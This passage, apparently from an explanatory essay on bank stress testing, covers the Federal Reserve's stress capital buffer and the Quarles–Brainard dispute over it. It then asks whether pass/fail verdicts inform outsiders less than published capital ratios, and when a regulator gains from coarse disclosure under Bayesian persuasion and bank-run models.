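If the bank is a G-SIB, it must also meet a surcharge. A surcharge of 2.5% would raise its total requirement to 10.4%. The Board can also require a further buffer from all large banks when lending grows too fast across the economy. This example assumes that buffer is zero.

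The formula includes dividends for the fourth to seventh quarters of the projection, which run from October to the following September, the same twelve months in which the buffer applies. The Board counted them because many banks kept paying dividends in the last crisis without considering how a long slump would affect them. It also noted that dividends tend to be high when the economy is strong, so counting them raises buffers in good years.

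The floor sets the buffer for banks that do well. If the example bank's capital ratio fell only to 10.9%, the formula would give 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7%, and the floor would raise the bank's buffer to 2.5%. It would then need a ratio of 7.0%, the same as under the old flat buffer.

### Nine quarters of payouts against four

The old test was stricter about payouts because it assumed that a bank would carry out its whole plan during the recession, including buybacks, for nine quarters. Suppose the same bank plans dividends worth 0.15% of risk-weighted assets each quarter, or 0.6% a year, and buybacks of the same size. If its capital ratio is lowest at the end of the nine quarters, all of these payouts count, and they total 2.7% of risk-weighted assets.

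| | Old test | Buffer from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 minimum | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Fall caused by the scenario | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Planned payouts counted | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Ratio needed without a surcharge | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Ratio needed with a 2.5% surcharge | 10.0% | 10.4% |

With a starting ratio of 12.0%, the bank would have passed the old test with 2.0 points to spare. Under the buffer, it has 4.1 points to spare if it is an ordinary large bank and 1.6 if it is a G-SIB with this surcharge. The G-SIB has less room than before because the old test left out the surcharge. The Fed had applied the surcharge only in the ordinary capital rules, where the minimum, fixed buffer and surcharge totaled 9.5%, slightly less than the 10.0% the stress test required.

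The invented bank exaggerates the effect, but the Board's estimates for real banks show the same pattern. The Board applied the new rule to the stress test results from 2013 to 2019 and found that CET1 requirements would have been, on average, $46 billion (7%) higher for the G-SIBs and $35 billion (10%) lower for the other banks, a net increase of $11 billion (1%).

The Board also stopped assuming that banks' assets would keep growing in the simulated recession, which lowers their capital ratios. Some commenters wanted to keep this assumption because it tested whether banks could go on lending. The Board chose to hold assets constant because it considered this simpler and thought it would still discourage banks from planning to cut credit.

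### From a yearly plan to a daily requirement

Under CCAR, a bank that received no objection in June could make the payouts in its plan from July until the following June, but had to ask the Fed before paying much more. The 2017 rule let a well-capitalised bank exceed its plan without permission by only 0.25% of its tier 1 capital, down from 1%, and stopped all banks from asking for more during the quarter in which the Fed ran the test.

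The buffer regulates a bank's capital and mostly leaves payout decisions to the bank. Since 2020 a bank has been able to pay out more than it planned if its capital stays above its requirement, and it only has to notify the Fed within 15 days. In exchange, the requirement applies every day. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Stress Capital Buffer* notes that the old single check let a bank's actual capital decline, within bounds, between one test and the next. The Fed now expects banks to know their capital position on any given day.

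A bank that falls short of its full buffer faces payout limits that tighten as the shortfall grows. The rule divides the buffer into four equal bands. A bank in the top band may pay out at most 60% of its eligible income in dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The limit is 40% in the second band and 20% in the third, and a bank in the lowest band may pay out nothing without permission. The bank in the example needs a ratio of 7.9%, so a ratio of 7.5% would put it in the top band. If it earned about $1 billion a quarter, it could still pay out about $600 million.

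The design nearly contained a cliff of its own. Under the earlier definition, eligible income was the past year's profit minus whatever the bank had already paid out. A healthy bank that passed all its profit on to shareholders would have had no eligible income, so a limit of 60% of that income would have allowed it to pay out nothing. Such a bank could have had to stop dividends entirely after slipping a tenth of a point below its requirement, perhaps only because a new test had raised its buffer. Quarles had warned of this in 2018. The final rule instead counts the bank's average quarterly profit, as long as its capital stays above the level the old flat buffer would have required.

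The Fed also changed when banks learn their result. It tells each bank its buffer by the end of June, and the bank then has two business days to revise its planned payouts. Under CCAR, banks could only cut their payouts at this stage, but since 2020 they can also raise them. The formula includes dividends, so if the bank in the example raised its dividends from 0.6% to 0.8%, its buffer would rise from 3.4% to 3.6%.

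### Quarles's case and Brainard's dissent

Quarles wanted the change partly because he thought the stress test and the ordinary capital rules, which the Fed had built side by side, overlapped needlessly. By the Fed's count, merging them cut the number of capital requirements a large bank had to meet from 13 to 8.

Quarles also thought the timing of CCAR was unfair, because a bank had to file its dividend plan before it knew its result. If it planned to pay too much, he said, it could be "publicly shamed" for failing, and if it planned to pay too little, investors would punish it for holding on to money it could have paid them. His point about paying too little is the stronger one, because since 2013 a bank that had planned to pay too much had been able to reduce its plan quietly. The Fed originally used this order so that banks would work out their own need for capital instead of waiting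 for its answer, and Quarles accepted that this had made sense at first.

Quarles's broadest argument, in *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Quarles* (2020), was that limits on payouts should depend as far as possible on clear, automatic rules, and less on regulators' case-by-case decisions. The buffer makes the last step automatic by using a formula to turn a bank's stress test result into a capital requirement. The Fed still writes the scenario and builds the models, so officials' judgement still affects the result. Banks have fought over the scenarios and models since 2024.

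In 2018 he had hoped to find an alternative to counting four quarters of dividends, but the final rule still counted them.

In *Statement by Governor Brainard* (2020), Brainard called herself an early proponent of the buffer and supported a single framework, provided it left the total amount of capital unchanged. She dissented because she thought this version would let large banks materially reduce their capital after several years of paying out more than they earned. She estimated that it would cut required CET1 capital by $60 billion, or 5%, and required tier 1 capital by about $100 billion, or 7%. Most of the reduction came from counting fewer payouts.

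Two members of the Board gave different figures for the effect on CET1 requirements, a rise of $11 billion and a fall of $60 billion, because they were measuring different things. The $11 billion is the Board's average over seven years of tests, and its estimates for single years range from a fall of $59 billion to a rise of $78 billion. Banks paid out little in 2013 and a great deal in 2019. The old test required them to hold capital to cover those payouts, so the new rule lowered requirements most in years when payouts were high. Brainard's $60 billion measures the effect from where banks stood in 2020, and it almost matches the bottom of the Board's range.

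Quarles wanted the Fed to judge the rule by its average effect over a full business cycle, not its effect at one moment. That is a reasonable test for a permanent rule, but his average includes years when banks were still rebuilding their capital after the crisis and paid out unusually little. It also doesn't address Brainard's objection, which was to loosening requirements late in a long expansion, when banks could most easily meet them.

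The two also disagreed about the cushion of capital that banks choose to hold above their requirements. Brainard expected actual CET1 capital to fall by $120 billion, twice the cut in the requirement, as these cushions shrank from nearly 2.5% of risk-weighted assets to just over 1%. Quarles replied that nothing in the rule gave banks a reason to shrink them. Brainard had the better evidence at the time, because she could point to many large banks that had told shareholders they would aim for lower capital ratios.

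Her forecast has not held up over the longer run. A drop of $120 billion, or 10%, would have lowered the average CET1 ratio from 12.2% at the end of 2019 to about 11%, but the banks in the 2026 test started from 12.8%. This does not show that the rule was harmless, because a pandemic and several years of changing buffers came in between, and banks might have held more capital without the rule.

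## Does a pass/fail verdict tell outsiders less than a number?

If a supervisor computes a pass/fail verdict from a bank's post-stress ratio, outsiders cannot learn more about the bank from the verdict than from the ratio. Anyone who knows the ratio and the hurdle can work out the verdict, but a "pass" isn't enough to work out the ratio. The EBA in 2014 and the Federal Reserve under CCAR both published ratios beside their verdicts, so outsiders mainly learned from the verdict what the supervisor would do next and, when the Fed objected on qualitative grounds, something about what examiners had found inside the bank.

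### Why the ratio contains at least as much

The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general form of this argument in the early 1950s. He compared "experiments", meaning any sources of evidence about something unknown. One experiment is at least as informative as another if someone with only the first result could generate the second from it, perhaps with a coin toss, without knowing the truth. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever they stand to gain or lose, can do at least as well with the first experiment as with the second.

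Of the invented banks from earlier, B ends the scenario at 5.6% and C at 9.0%, so both pass a 5.5% hurdle. Suppose a lender would make €1 million by lending to C and lose €3 million by lending to B. If the lender sees the ratios, it lends only to C and makes €1 million. If it sees only the verdicts, it can't tell B from C, so its best choice is to lend to neither and make nothing. A lender whose own cut-off is 5.5% would do equally well with either format. No lender would do worse with the ratios, because anyone who has them can still apply the hurdle.

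The theorem is limited to one reader and a fixed piece of evidence. It leaves out how other people react to the same news, and their reactions can give a regulator reasons to withhold the ratio. It also assumes that reading takes no effort, but a small depositor with no time to study thousands of figures may do better with a verdict. And it cannot rank two pieces of evidence when neither can be generated from the other.

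### What the verdicts added

A reader who saw in 2014 that a bank had finished at 5.4% learned nothing more about the bank from hearing that it had a shortfall. The hurdle was useful because outsiders could see from it at what point supervisors would act. They therefore lost information about the supervisors, but not about the banks, when the hurdle was dropped in 2016.

The hurdle also settled which capital ratio counted. The EU was phasing in a stricter definition of capital over several years, so each bank had a "transitional" ratio under the rules then in force and a "fully loaded" ratio calculated as if the new rules already applied in full. The European Banking Authority's *2016 EU-Wide Stress Test Results* (2016) gave both. On average they ended close together, at 9.4% and 9.2%, but for a few banks the phasing-in explained about half of the fall in the transitional ratio. Without a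 hurdle, readers had to choose which ratio to use when judging a bank.

The Fed's qualitative objection was a different kind of verdict because nobody could compute it from the published ratios. BB&T received one in 2013 despite having some of the strongest ratios in the test. The objection did not reveal a bank's ratios either. Blackwell's ordering, which ranks one source of information above another only if it is at least as useful for every decision, does not rank the two, and outsiders were best off with both.

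Through conditional approvals, the Fed also disclosed some weaknesses that were not serious enough for a rejection. Kohn and Liang (2019), in *Understanding the Effects of the U.S. Stress Tests*, interviewed 17 current and former supervisors, bankers and other observers, who all thought that the tests and the public assessments had greatly improved risk management. Many of them had worked on the tests, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. But outsiders could not have used the ratios to see the improvement they described.

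### A result close to the line

Verdicts and ratios share a weakness, since both come from an estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate of a bank's post-stress ratio has a standard error of 0.5 points. This roughly means that if the scenario happened, the bank's ratio would land within 0.5 points of the estimate about two times in three. Nobody can measure the true standard error directly, because the scenario never happens exactly as the supervisors wrote it.

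A reader who knows nothing else about a bank can treat its true ratio as normally distributed around the estimate. Bank B passed with 5.6%, which is 0.1 points above the 5.5% hurdle, or 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 standard errors. About 42% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.2 standard errors below its centre, so there is about a 42% chance that B's true ratio is below the hurdle. By the same arithmetic, there is about a 42% chance that the true ratio of bank A, which failed with 5.4%, is above it.

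The table gives the chance that a bank's true ratio is below 5.5% for three sizes of standard error. It includes a fourth bank, with an estimate of 6.5%.

| Estimated ratio | Verdict | Standard error 0.1 | Standard error 0.5 | Standard error 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% (A) | Fail | 84% | 58% | 54% |
| 5.6% (B) | Pass | 16% | 42% | 46% |
| 6.5% | Pass | Under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
| 9.0% (C) | Pass | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

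Ratios of 5.6% and 9.0% let outsiders tell B from C, which two "pass" verdicts do not, but outsiders still don't know which column of the table applies. B's pass is fairly safe if the standard error is 0.1 and close to a coin toss if it is 1.0. A ratio published to one or two decimal places without a margin of error doesn't show which is the case, and neither does the verdict.

Most readers know something else about banks, and it changes the odds. Suppose a reader expects large banks to finish at 9.4% on average, as they did in 2016, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An estimate far below that average is more likely to be too low than too high. Bayes' rule weights the estimate and the average by one over their squared errors, which gives the estimate a weight of 4 and the average 0.25. B's most likely ratio becomes 5.8%, and its chance of being below the hurdle drops from 42% to 25%.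 A's most likely ratio becomes 5.6%, and its chance of being below the hurdle drops to 39%, so this reader should think that A probably had enough capital even though it failed. A reader who already had doubts about a particular bank would adjust in the other direction.

Some errors affect every bank in the same way. If a model understates mortgage losses at every bank, the ranking of similar banks stays about right, but they all look further above the hurdle than they are. Since the Fed uses the same models for all banks, its ranking may be more reliable than its verdict on a bank near the hurdle. European banks use their own models, so more of the error differs from bank to bank, which makes the ranking less reliable too.

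Supervisors have published a little about these errors. In its 2025 results, the EBA compared the conduct-risk losses (fines and compensation for misconduct) that banks projected in 2023 under the baseline scenario with their actual losses in 2023 and 2024. Banks tended to underestimate losses in the second year. The European Central Bank's *Stress test shows that euro area banking sector is resilient* (2025) describes sensitivity analyses that vary interest rates and tariffs. These analyses show how much the results depend on the scenario, but not how far off a bank's ratio may be under the scenario that supervisors chose.

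### What share prices can show

If investors learned something from a verdict that they could not get from the ratio, share prices should react separately to the verdict. Researchers usually look for such reactions with an event study. They estimate how a bank's shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return is the rest of the movement around the publication date.

*Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, 2020) examines market reactions to twelve stress tests between 2010 and 2018, seven American and five European. On the first trading day after the results, shares of passing banks returned 0.50 percentage points more than expected, and shares of failing banks returned 1.74 points less. The cost of insuring the banks' debt against default fell by about 0.5% for banks that passed and rose by about 0.8% for banks that failed. The American and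 European reactions were not significantly different. The sample has 361 passes but only 31 failures, and the share-price result for failing banks is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

The 2.24-point gap between passing and failing banks does not measure the effect of the verdict alone, because failing banks usually had lower ratios too. Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques (2022), in *The Certification Role of the EU-Wide Stress Testing Exercises*, studied the EU-wide tests of 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, with an average of 37 listed banks in each. They found that, after allowing for differences in size and leverage, a post-stress ratio one point higher went with an abnormal return 0.34 points higher.

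The two results can be compared only roughly because their samples and the lengths of their event windows differ. At 0.34 points of return per point of capital, a 6.6-point difference in the capital ratio would produce the whole gap in returns that Ahnert and colleagues found, without any effect from the verdict. In 2014 the failing banks finished more than 3 points below the average ratio of 8.5%, which would account for at least 1 point of the gap. The verdict may explain some of the rest, but this comparison does not establish that it does.

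Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques also found that in all four tests, the link between ratios and returns was weak on the day before publication and significant on the day after. Three of those tests had no verdict, so investors did use the ratios without one. To compare banks, the researchers set their own cutoffs, classing the top third in each test as good performers and the bottom third as bad. Bad performers' shares lost 0.80 points on average and became more volatile, while good performers' shares gained 0.18 points and became less volatile. A bank could be in the bottom third with a ratio well above the old 5.5% hurdle.

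The effect of a verdict seems easier to find in the American qualitative objections, because a bank could receive one even with a good capital ratio. Ahnert and colleagues found that shares fell by 1.96 points after a qualitative objection and by 1.71 after a quantitative one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Investors may have inferred that examiners had seen something bad, and they may also have reacted to the restriction on dividends, which was the same in both cases. The averages are also shaky because Ahnert and colleagues count ten qualitative and six quantitative objections in one place, which matches the Fed's record, but reverse the numbers in another. They also used the parent's shares when a tested bank had none of its own. Most of the qualitative objections went to subsidiaries of foreign banks, so much of the measured reaction is in the shares of parent groups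 that did most of their business elsewhere.

Among the six quantitative failures, shares tended to fall further when the shortfall was bigger, with a correlation of -0.33. This would fit with investors reacting to the size of the shortfall and not just to the verdict, but six cases are too few for a significance test, and Ahnert and colleagues rightly did not run one.

They also tested how well outsiders could have predicted the verdicts. Using information that was public the day after each test was announced, such as a bank's spare capital and its bad loans, their model identified 8 of 10 failures in the sample they used to build it and 6 of 8 in a separate sample. If investors could predict most failures months ahead, the verdicts were only partly new information to them.

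Comparing rounds with and without a verdict is harder still. Durrani, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2022), in *Does the disclosure of stress test results affect market behaviour?*, measured the size of abnormal returns, whether up or down, for 43 euro area banks. The reaction was large in 2014, smaller in 2016 and 2018, and larger again in 2020 and 2021. The EBA dropped the hurdle after 2014, but the researchers attribute the smaller reactions to other causes. The 2014 test was especially important, coming after the debt crisis and just before the ECB took over supervision, and later results were more predictable. They link the later rise to uncertainty during the pandemic. The EBA had not brought back the hurdle by then, so markets can react strongly without a verdict.

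In *Do stress tests matter?*, Georgescu, Gross and colleagues ran an event study of the 2014 and 2016 rounds and found that investors learned something new from the disclosures. Central Banking's *Stress tests uncovered new data on large banks* adds that markets reacted differently in the two years. But the 2016 round dropped the asset quality review as well as the pass/fail hurdle, and it covered fewer and better-capitalised banks, so comparing the two years cannot isolate the effect of dropping the hurdle.

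Ahnert and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the 5.5% hurdle to the 2016 and 2018 results as if it still existed, which makes their study less useful here. This added one failure to their sample. Their main results hold without it, but the sample then has no European failures after 2014. A sharper test would compare banks just below a hurdle with banks just above it, like A and B, which have nearly the same ratio but opposite verdicts. With 31 failures spread over twelve tests, though, few banks would be close enough to the hurdle.

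### Monte dei Paschi in 2016

The extra failure was the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena. De Groen (2016) wrote in *A closer look at Banca Monte dei Paschi*, published the day before the results came out, that the bank was expected to fail. He said it had failed or nearly failed every EU-wide exercise of the previous six years and, after almost every one, had raised just enough capital to get by, twice with money from the Italian state.

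The adverse scenario more than wiped out the bank's CET1 capital. According to the EBA, it fell from €8.5 billion to minus €1.6 billion, after €7.7 billion of losses on loans and similar assets. Monte dei Paschi di Siena (2016) acknowledged a very severe impact and a CET1 ratio of -2.2%, and noted in the same statement that the test had no pass/fail threshold.

Some newspapers still reported a failure after the European bank stress tests dropped their pass or fail marks. The Irish Times' *AIB performs poorly in latest European bank stress test* noted the change and, in the same sentence, called Monte dei Paschi "the clear failure". The headline of Gulf Times' *Monte Paschi to raise capital after failing in EU stress test* did not mention the change. The article reported that the bank wanted to raise €5 billion in what would be its third share sale in two years.

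It is hard to fault them, because a ratio of -2.2% is below the 5.5% hurdle used in 2014, below the legal minimum of 4.5% and below zero. The bank fails under any threshold a reader might reasonably choose, so an official verdict would have added little. The choice of threshold matters for banks in the middle of the range, and readers in 2016 disagreed about those.

For example, The Independent reported that Allied Irish Banks' ratio had fallen from 13.11% to 4.31%, which would have failed the 5.5% hurdle used in 2014. But Alvarez & Marsal, using the same hurdle, had counted Monte dei Paschi as the only failure. The newspaper probably used the fully loaded ratio and the consultancy the transitional one. Both are defensible, and in 2014 the EBA would have decided which one counted.

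Others set aside the old hurdle. The rating agency Moody's, as quoted by Forexlive, compared the five Italian banks in the test with its own expectations and was content with the four that finished above 7%. Some economists questioned the test itself. Money and Banking's blog post *Are European stress tests stressful enough* called the EBA's scenarios suspect and cited research by Acharya, Pierret and Steffen that re-estimated European banks' capital shortfalls under that year's US standards. Outsiders could not have done this analysis with only a list of passes and failures. The published data let them disagree with the tester in detail, but they had to do the analysis themselves and reached different conclusions.

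### How many banks failed in 2025?

The 2025 results show how much the answers can vary with the pass mark chosen. Neither the EBA nor the ECB, which tested 45 medium-sized banks alongside the EBA's sample, set one. The table applies five possible pass marks to the EBA's 64 banks in the adverse scenario. The first and fourth come from Alvarez & Marsal's *2025 EBA Stress Test* (2025) and the others from the EBA.

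| Line | Banks on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| The 2014 hurdle, CET1 ratio of 5.5% | 0 |
| Each bank's own CET1 requirement | 0 |
| Each bank's own leverage requirement | 1 |
| Fully loaded CET1 ratio of 9% | 5 |
| Limits on payouts in at least one year | 17 |

Eleven years after the EBA last used the 5.5% hurdle, Alvarez & Marsal still measured each bank's headroom against it. In their report for Reuters, Za and Koranyi explained that there was no pass/fail threshold but led with the banks' ability to meet their requirements. They noted that the EBA had not named the one bank that breached its leverage requirement, though it had published the data for every lender. The EBA had in effect given the public a verdict, since anyone willing to go through the data could identify the bank.

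The banks chose comparisons that suited them. Za and Koranyi reported that Deutsche Bank described its 10.2% as below average but better than the 8.1% it had scored two years earlier. In Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds euro area banks resilient under adverse stress test scenario* (2025), one bank boasted that only six of the 45 banks in its group had achieved the same result. According to the article, the test was not pass-or-fail.

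Most of these lines refer to how much capital a bank has left at the end of the scenario. The European Central Bank explains that Pillar 2 guidance starts from the largest fall in the bank's capital ratio during the scenario. A bank that falls from 18% to 12% would clear every capital line in the table, yet it would start from a higher level of guidance than a bank that falls from 9.5% to 8.0%. An outsider comparing only their final ratios would rank the second bank as weaker.

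## When could a regulator do better by publishing only a coarse verdict?

A regulator can gain from a coarse verdict when strong and weak banks receive the same grade and investors will fund the whole group. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which covers only a single reader. The gain depends on the regulator following a rule it fixed in advance, on the underlying numbers staying private, and on weak banks being worth funding. The EBA and the Federal Reserve publish every bank's ratio, so they have given up most of the possible gain from a coarse verdict.

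### Forty banks, eighty banks or none

In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out a theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which one party chooses a rule for producing evidence and another party uses the evidence to make a decision. The second party knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion from the evidence, so the first can't deceive it, but the first can choose a rule that produces vague evidence.

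Suppose a regulator tests 100 banks, of which 40 are sound. The regulator can tell which ones are sound, but investors know only that 40% are. An investor gains €1 million by funding a sound bank and loses €1 million by funding an unsound one, so investors fund any bank they think is at least 50% likely to be sound.

Suppose 40 of 100 banks are sound, and investors fund a bank only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Without a test, every bank looks 40% likely to be sound, so investors fund none. If the regulator publishes its full results, they fund the 40 sound banks. Now suppose it publishes only pass or fail, and passes the 40 sound banks and 40 randomly chosen unsound ones. Each passing bank is then 50% likely to be sound, so investors fund all 80, even though they know half are unsound.

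No rule can get more than 80 banks funded. Investors fund a group of banks only if at least half are sound, and there are only 40 sound banks, so the limit is 40 / 0.5 = 80. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2023) states the general constraint that the beliefs a test produces must average out to the belief people held before it.

The same division gives the answer for other investors. The table shows how much the regulator can achieve as investors become harder to persuade.

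| Chance of soundness that investors need | Unsound banks the regulator can pass | Banks funded |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 100 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 |
| 60% | 26 | 66 |
| 80% | 10 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 |

The regulator's gain comes at the investors' expense. With full disclosure, investors make €40 million in total. With the coarse verdict, they make €40 million on the sound banks but lose the same amount on the unsound ones, so they make nothing overall. This is consistent with Blackwell's result that readers do no better with less information. The coarse verdict is an improvement only if keeping the 40 unsound banks funded is worth more than €40 million to society, perhaps because their collapse would damage other banks and their borrowers.

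### Why the regulator has to commit

This assumes that the regulator follows its rule after it has seen the results. But it would also like investors to fund the 20 failing banks, and nothing in the example stops it from passing them. If investors expect this, they learn nothing from a pass. They again put every bank at 40% and fund none of them. A regulator that cannot commit to its rule therefore gets zero, which is worse than the 40 it would get by publishing everything.

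The rule that gets 80 banks funded has no margin for error. If the regulator passes one more unsound bank, the share of sound banks in the group drops to 40 out of 81, or 49.4%, and all of them lose their funding. A careful regulator would stop earlier. If it passed 30 unsound banks, it would get 70 funded, and investors would still fund the group if they later learned that ten more unsound banks had passed by mistake.

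A regulator may also be unable to commit to a policy on whether to publish at all. Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* reports that regulators try to adjust their transparency to the state of the economy but find it difficult. It discusses a 2015 model of bank runs by Matthieu Bouvard, Pierre Chaigneau and Adolfo de Motta, in which the regulator publishes either everything or nothing. Publishing helps in a crisis, when investors would otherwise run from every bank, and hurts in calm times, when it can set off runs on banks that would have survived. But if the regulator publishes only in a crisis, investors take publication as a sign of one, so the regulator is tempted to withhold results when publishing them would help most.

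*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) shows that leaving the rule vague never helps a regulator if investors have only two options, such as funding a bank or not. The result assumes that investors dislike not knowing which rule produced the verdict and that they stick to the plan that looked best before the verdict.

Vagueness can help when there are at least three options. The worked example is a stress test in which the banking sector is equally likely to be in good or bad health. An investor can choose an investment that suits a healthy sector, one that suits an unhealthy sector, or a speculative bet that pays off only when banks are in trouble and always harms the economy. If the regulator reveals everything, the investor speculates whenever the news is bad, and the regulator's average payoff is -1 (the units are arbitrary). Revealing nothing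 gives 0.5, and the best clear rule gives 1.25. Under this rule, the regulator reports good health in only three quarters of the good cases and gives one gloomier message in all other cases. An investor who hears that message still sees a one in five chance that the sector is healthy, which is just enough to prevent speculation.

In this version the regulator hides some good news to make the bad news less damaging, whereas in the first example it hid bad news by grouping it with good news. Both rules put different cases under one label, and both stop working if the regulator departs from them once it knows the results.

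### Goldstein and Leitner on banks that insure each other

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) examines a different reason for coarseness. Banks protect themselves against bad luck by sharing risks with other banks and investors, which works only while nobody knows who will be unlucky. Similarly, homeowners can insure each other against fire only before one of their houses is burning. Economists call the loss of insurance when such information comes out the Hirshleifer effect, after a 1971 paper.

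In the model, each bank owns an asset. The regulator can forecast part of its value, and the rest depends on a shock nobody can foresee. A bank suffers an extra loss if it ends up with less cash than a critical level, set here at 1. To avoid this risk, it can sell the asset for what the market expects it to be worth, given what the public knows. The sale represents all the ways banks share risk.

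Take four invented banks whose forecast values are 1.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and suppose that the banks don't know these forecasts either.

| What the regulator publishes | Price each bank can get | Banks sure to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 for all four | None |
| Every forecast | 1.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | One |
| A high score for the first three, a low score for the last | 1.0 for the first three, 0.6 for the last | Three |

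The high-score group averages exactly 1, so the strong bank's surplus of 0.3 covers the two middling banks' shortfalls. This is the same pooling as in the example with 100 banks. Goldstein and Leitner find that pooling is the best rule in what they call bad times, when banks are on average below the critical level. In normal times, when the average is at or above that level, the regulator should publish nothing. If the fourth bank's forecast were 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average would be 1.0 and publishing nothing would protect all four.

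The best rule sometimes favours the weaker of two weak banks. Suppose the strong bank has only 0.2 to spare, and the unforeseeable shock adds 0.1 to a bank's value nine times out of ten and takes away 0.9 otherwise. A bank with a forecast of 0.9 will probably reach 1 by itself, so a high score saves it only one time in ten. A bank with a forecast of 0.8 can never reach 1 by itself, so a high score always saves it, and the regulator does best by giving it the high score. In general, the regulator weighs how much each weak bank gains from a high score against how much of the strong bank's surplus it uses up, and the best choice depends on the kind of shocks that banks face.

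The results change if banks know what the regulator has found but the market does not. A bank that knows its asset is worth 1.3 may refuse to sell it for 1.0. To keep strong banks in the arrangement, the regulator has to put them in groups with higher averages, which usually takes more than two grades. It may also have to disclose something even in normal times. Goldstein and Leitner find that the regulator then groups the strongest banks with the weakest of those it wants to save, and moderately strong banks with moderately weak ones.

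A weak bank can end up better off than a stronger one under such a rule, and banks might then throw away assets to look weaker. Goldstein and Leitner therefore add two practical limits: stronger banks must do better than weaker ones, and the regulator can't pick banks at random. With these limits, stronger banks always get at least as good a grade as weaker ones, and the best rule generally has two cut-offs and so three grades. In some cases, no other policy does as well as publishing everything. A pass/fail verdict is therefore the best policy only under some of their assumptions, mainly that banks know no more than the market does.

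### Inostroza and Pavan on runs

Investors in a bank run, unlike those in the first example, care what other investors do, because a bank that would survive if its lenders stayed can fail if enough of them leave. In *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2025), Inostroza and Pavan study which announcements prevent runs when the regulator assumes the worst about how investors will behave.

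Each bank has a strength, θ, and survives if the share of investors who fund it is greater than 1 − θ. A bank with a strength of 0.3 needs funding from more than 70% of investors. A bank at or below 0 fails whatever investors do, and a bank above 1 always survives. Between 0 and 1, survival depends on what investors expect each other to do. Each investor has some private information about the bank.

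Suppose for now that investors have no private information, bank strengths are spread evenly from -1 to 2, and an investor funds a bank only if its chance of survival is above 52%. If the regulator publishes each bank's strength, investors may run from every bank at or below 1, since nobody wants to stay if everyone else is leaving. In the worst case, only the top third of banks survive.

Passing every bank above 0 would not prevent these runs. Half of the passing banks are above 1, so an investor who fears that all the others will leave sees only a 50% chance of survival and leaves too. But if the regulator raises the pass mark to 0.08, 52.1% of passing banks are strong enough to survive a run. Funding a passing bank is then worthwhile whatever other investors do, so all investors fund it, and 64% of all banks survive. The coarse verdict nearly doubles the number of survivors, although banks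 between 0.08 and 1 are safe only because investors can't tell them from the strong ones.

Inostroza and Pavan prove three main results for the case with private information.

A regulator can turn any disclosure policy with a well-defined worst-case outcome into one under which all investors do the same thing after each announcement. To do so, it adds to the original announcement whether the bank would have survived the worst-case response to that announcement. Each bank's chance of default stays the same, neither the regulator nor any investor is worse off, and some investors are better off.

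**Pass/fail is enough.** The regulator needs to publish nothing beyond a pass or fail if investors' private signals satisfy a condition called log-supermodularity. Write p(x|θ) for the likelihood that an investor receives signal x about a bank of strength θ. The condition is that for any two signals x′ < x″ and any two strengths θ′ < θ″,

p(x″|θ″) × p(x′|θ′) ≥ p(x″|θ′) × p(x′|θ″).

In words, the stronger a bank is, the more likely it must be to produce the higher of any two signals rather than the lower. Signals with normally distributed errors meet this condition. The condition guarantees that an investor who starts out more optimistic than another stays more optimistic after any announcement, so the regulator can't gain by disclosing more.

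**A simple cut-off is enough.** The best rule passes every bank above some strength and fails the rest if log-supermodularity holds together with two further requirements, which Inostroza and Pavan call Condition M:

- Take the most optimistic signal at which an investor might still refuse to fund a passing bank, under any policy that makes all investors act alike. Someone with that signal must think it possible that the bank's strength is 0 or less.
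- The regulator must care enough more about saving stronger banks. Let D(θ) be its gain when all investors fund a bank of strength θ instead of none, and b(θ) an investor's payoff (a negative number) from funding a bank that defaults. For strengths θ₀ < θ₁ between 0 and 1, D(θ₁)/D(θ₀) must be greater than p(x|θ₁)b(θ₁) / [p(x|θ₀)b(θ₀)]. This has to hold for every signal x up to the one just described that can occur at θ₀ and that would leave bank θ₁ in default if only investors with higher signals funded it.

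A regulator that wants as few defaults as possible can violate the second requirement, because D is then the same for every bank. It may save more banks by passing some narrow bands of weaker banks and failing some stronger banks between those bands, which makes it harder for investors to work out together how strong a passing bank is. A supervisor would probably struggle to defend such a rule in public.

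They also give an example in which pass/fail is not enough. Strengths again run from -1 to 2, but the private signals break the condition because the better signal is sometimes more common among weaker banks. No pass/fail test can save every bank with strength above 0. The regulator can save them all by also announcing whether a passing bank's strength is close to 1 or far from it. The announcement changes which investors are the optimists, and in both cases the optimists are willing to fund the bank on their own, which persuades the others.

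These results hold when the bank's strength and investors' choices fully determine whether it defaults. If unforeseeable shocks also matter, the pass/fail result needs another condition: when investors fund a bank only if their signal exceeds some level, their payoff from funding it must switch from negative to positive just once as the bank gets stronger. The cut-off result needs further conditions, including that the regulator's interests are not too far from those of investors.

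The model's result depends on investors' fear of what other investors will do. If a bank has a single investor who also wants to avoid default, the regulator can simply pass every bank above 0. The case for a coarse verdict is therefore stronger for banks that depend on many nervous lenders than for banks with a few large ones.

### Raising capital before the verdict

Supervisors can also make banks raise capital, and it matters whether they do this before or after announcing results. In the example of the 100 banks, suppose the regulator makes all of them raise capital before it announces anything, and this makes ten of the 60 unsound banks sound. Half of the banks are now sound, and investors fund all 100 without any verdict. If the regulator had named the 60 unsound banks first, those banks would have had to raise capital from investors who knew they were unsound.

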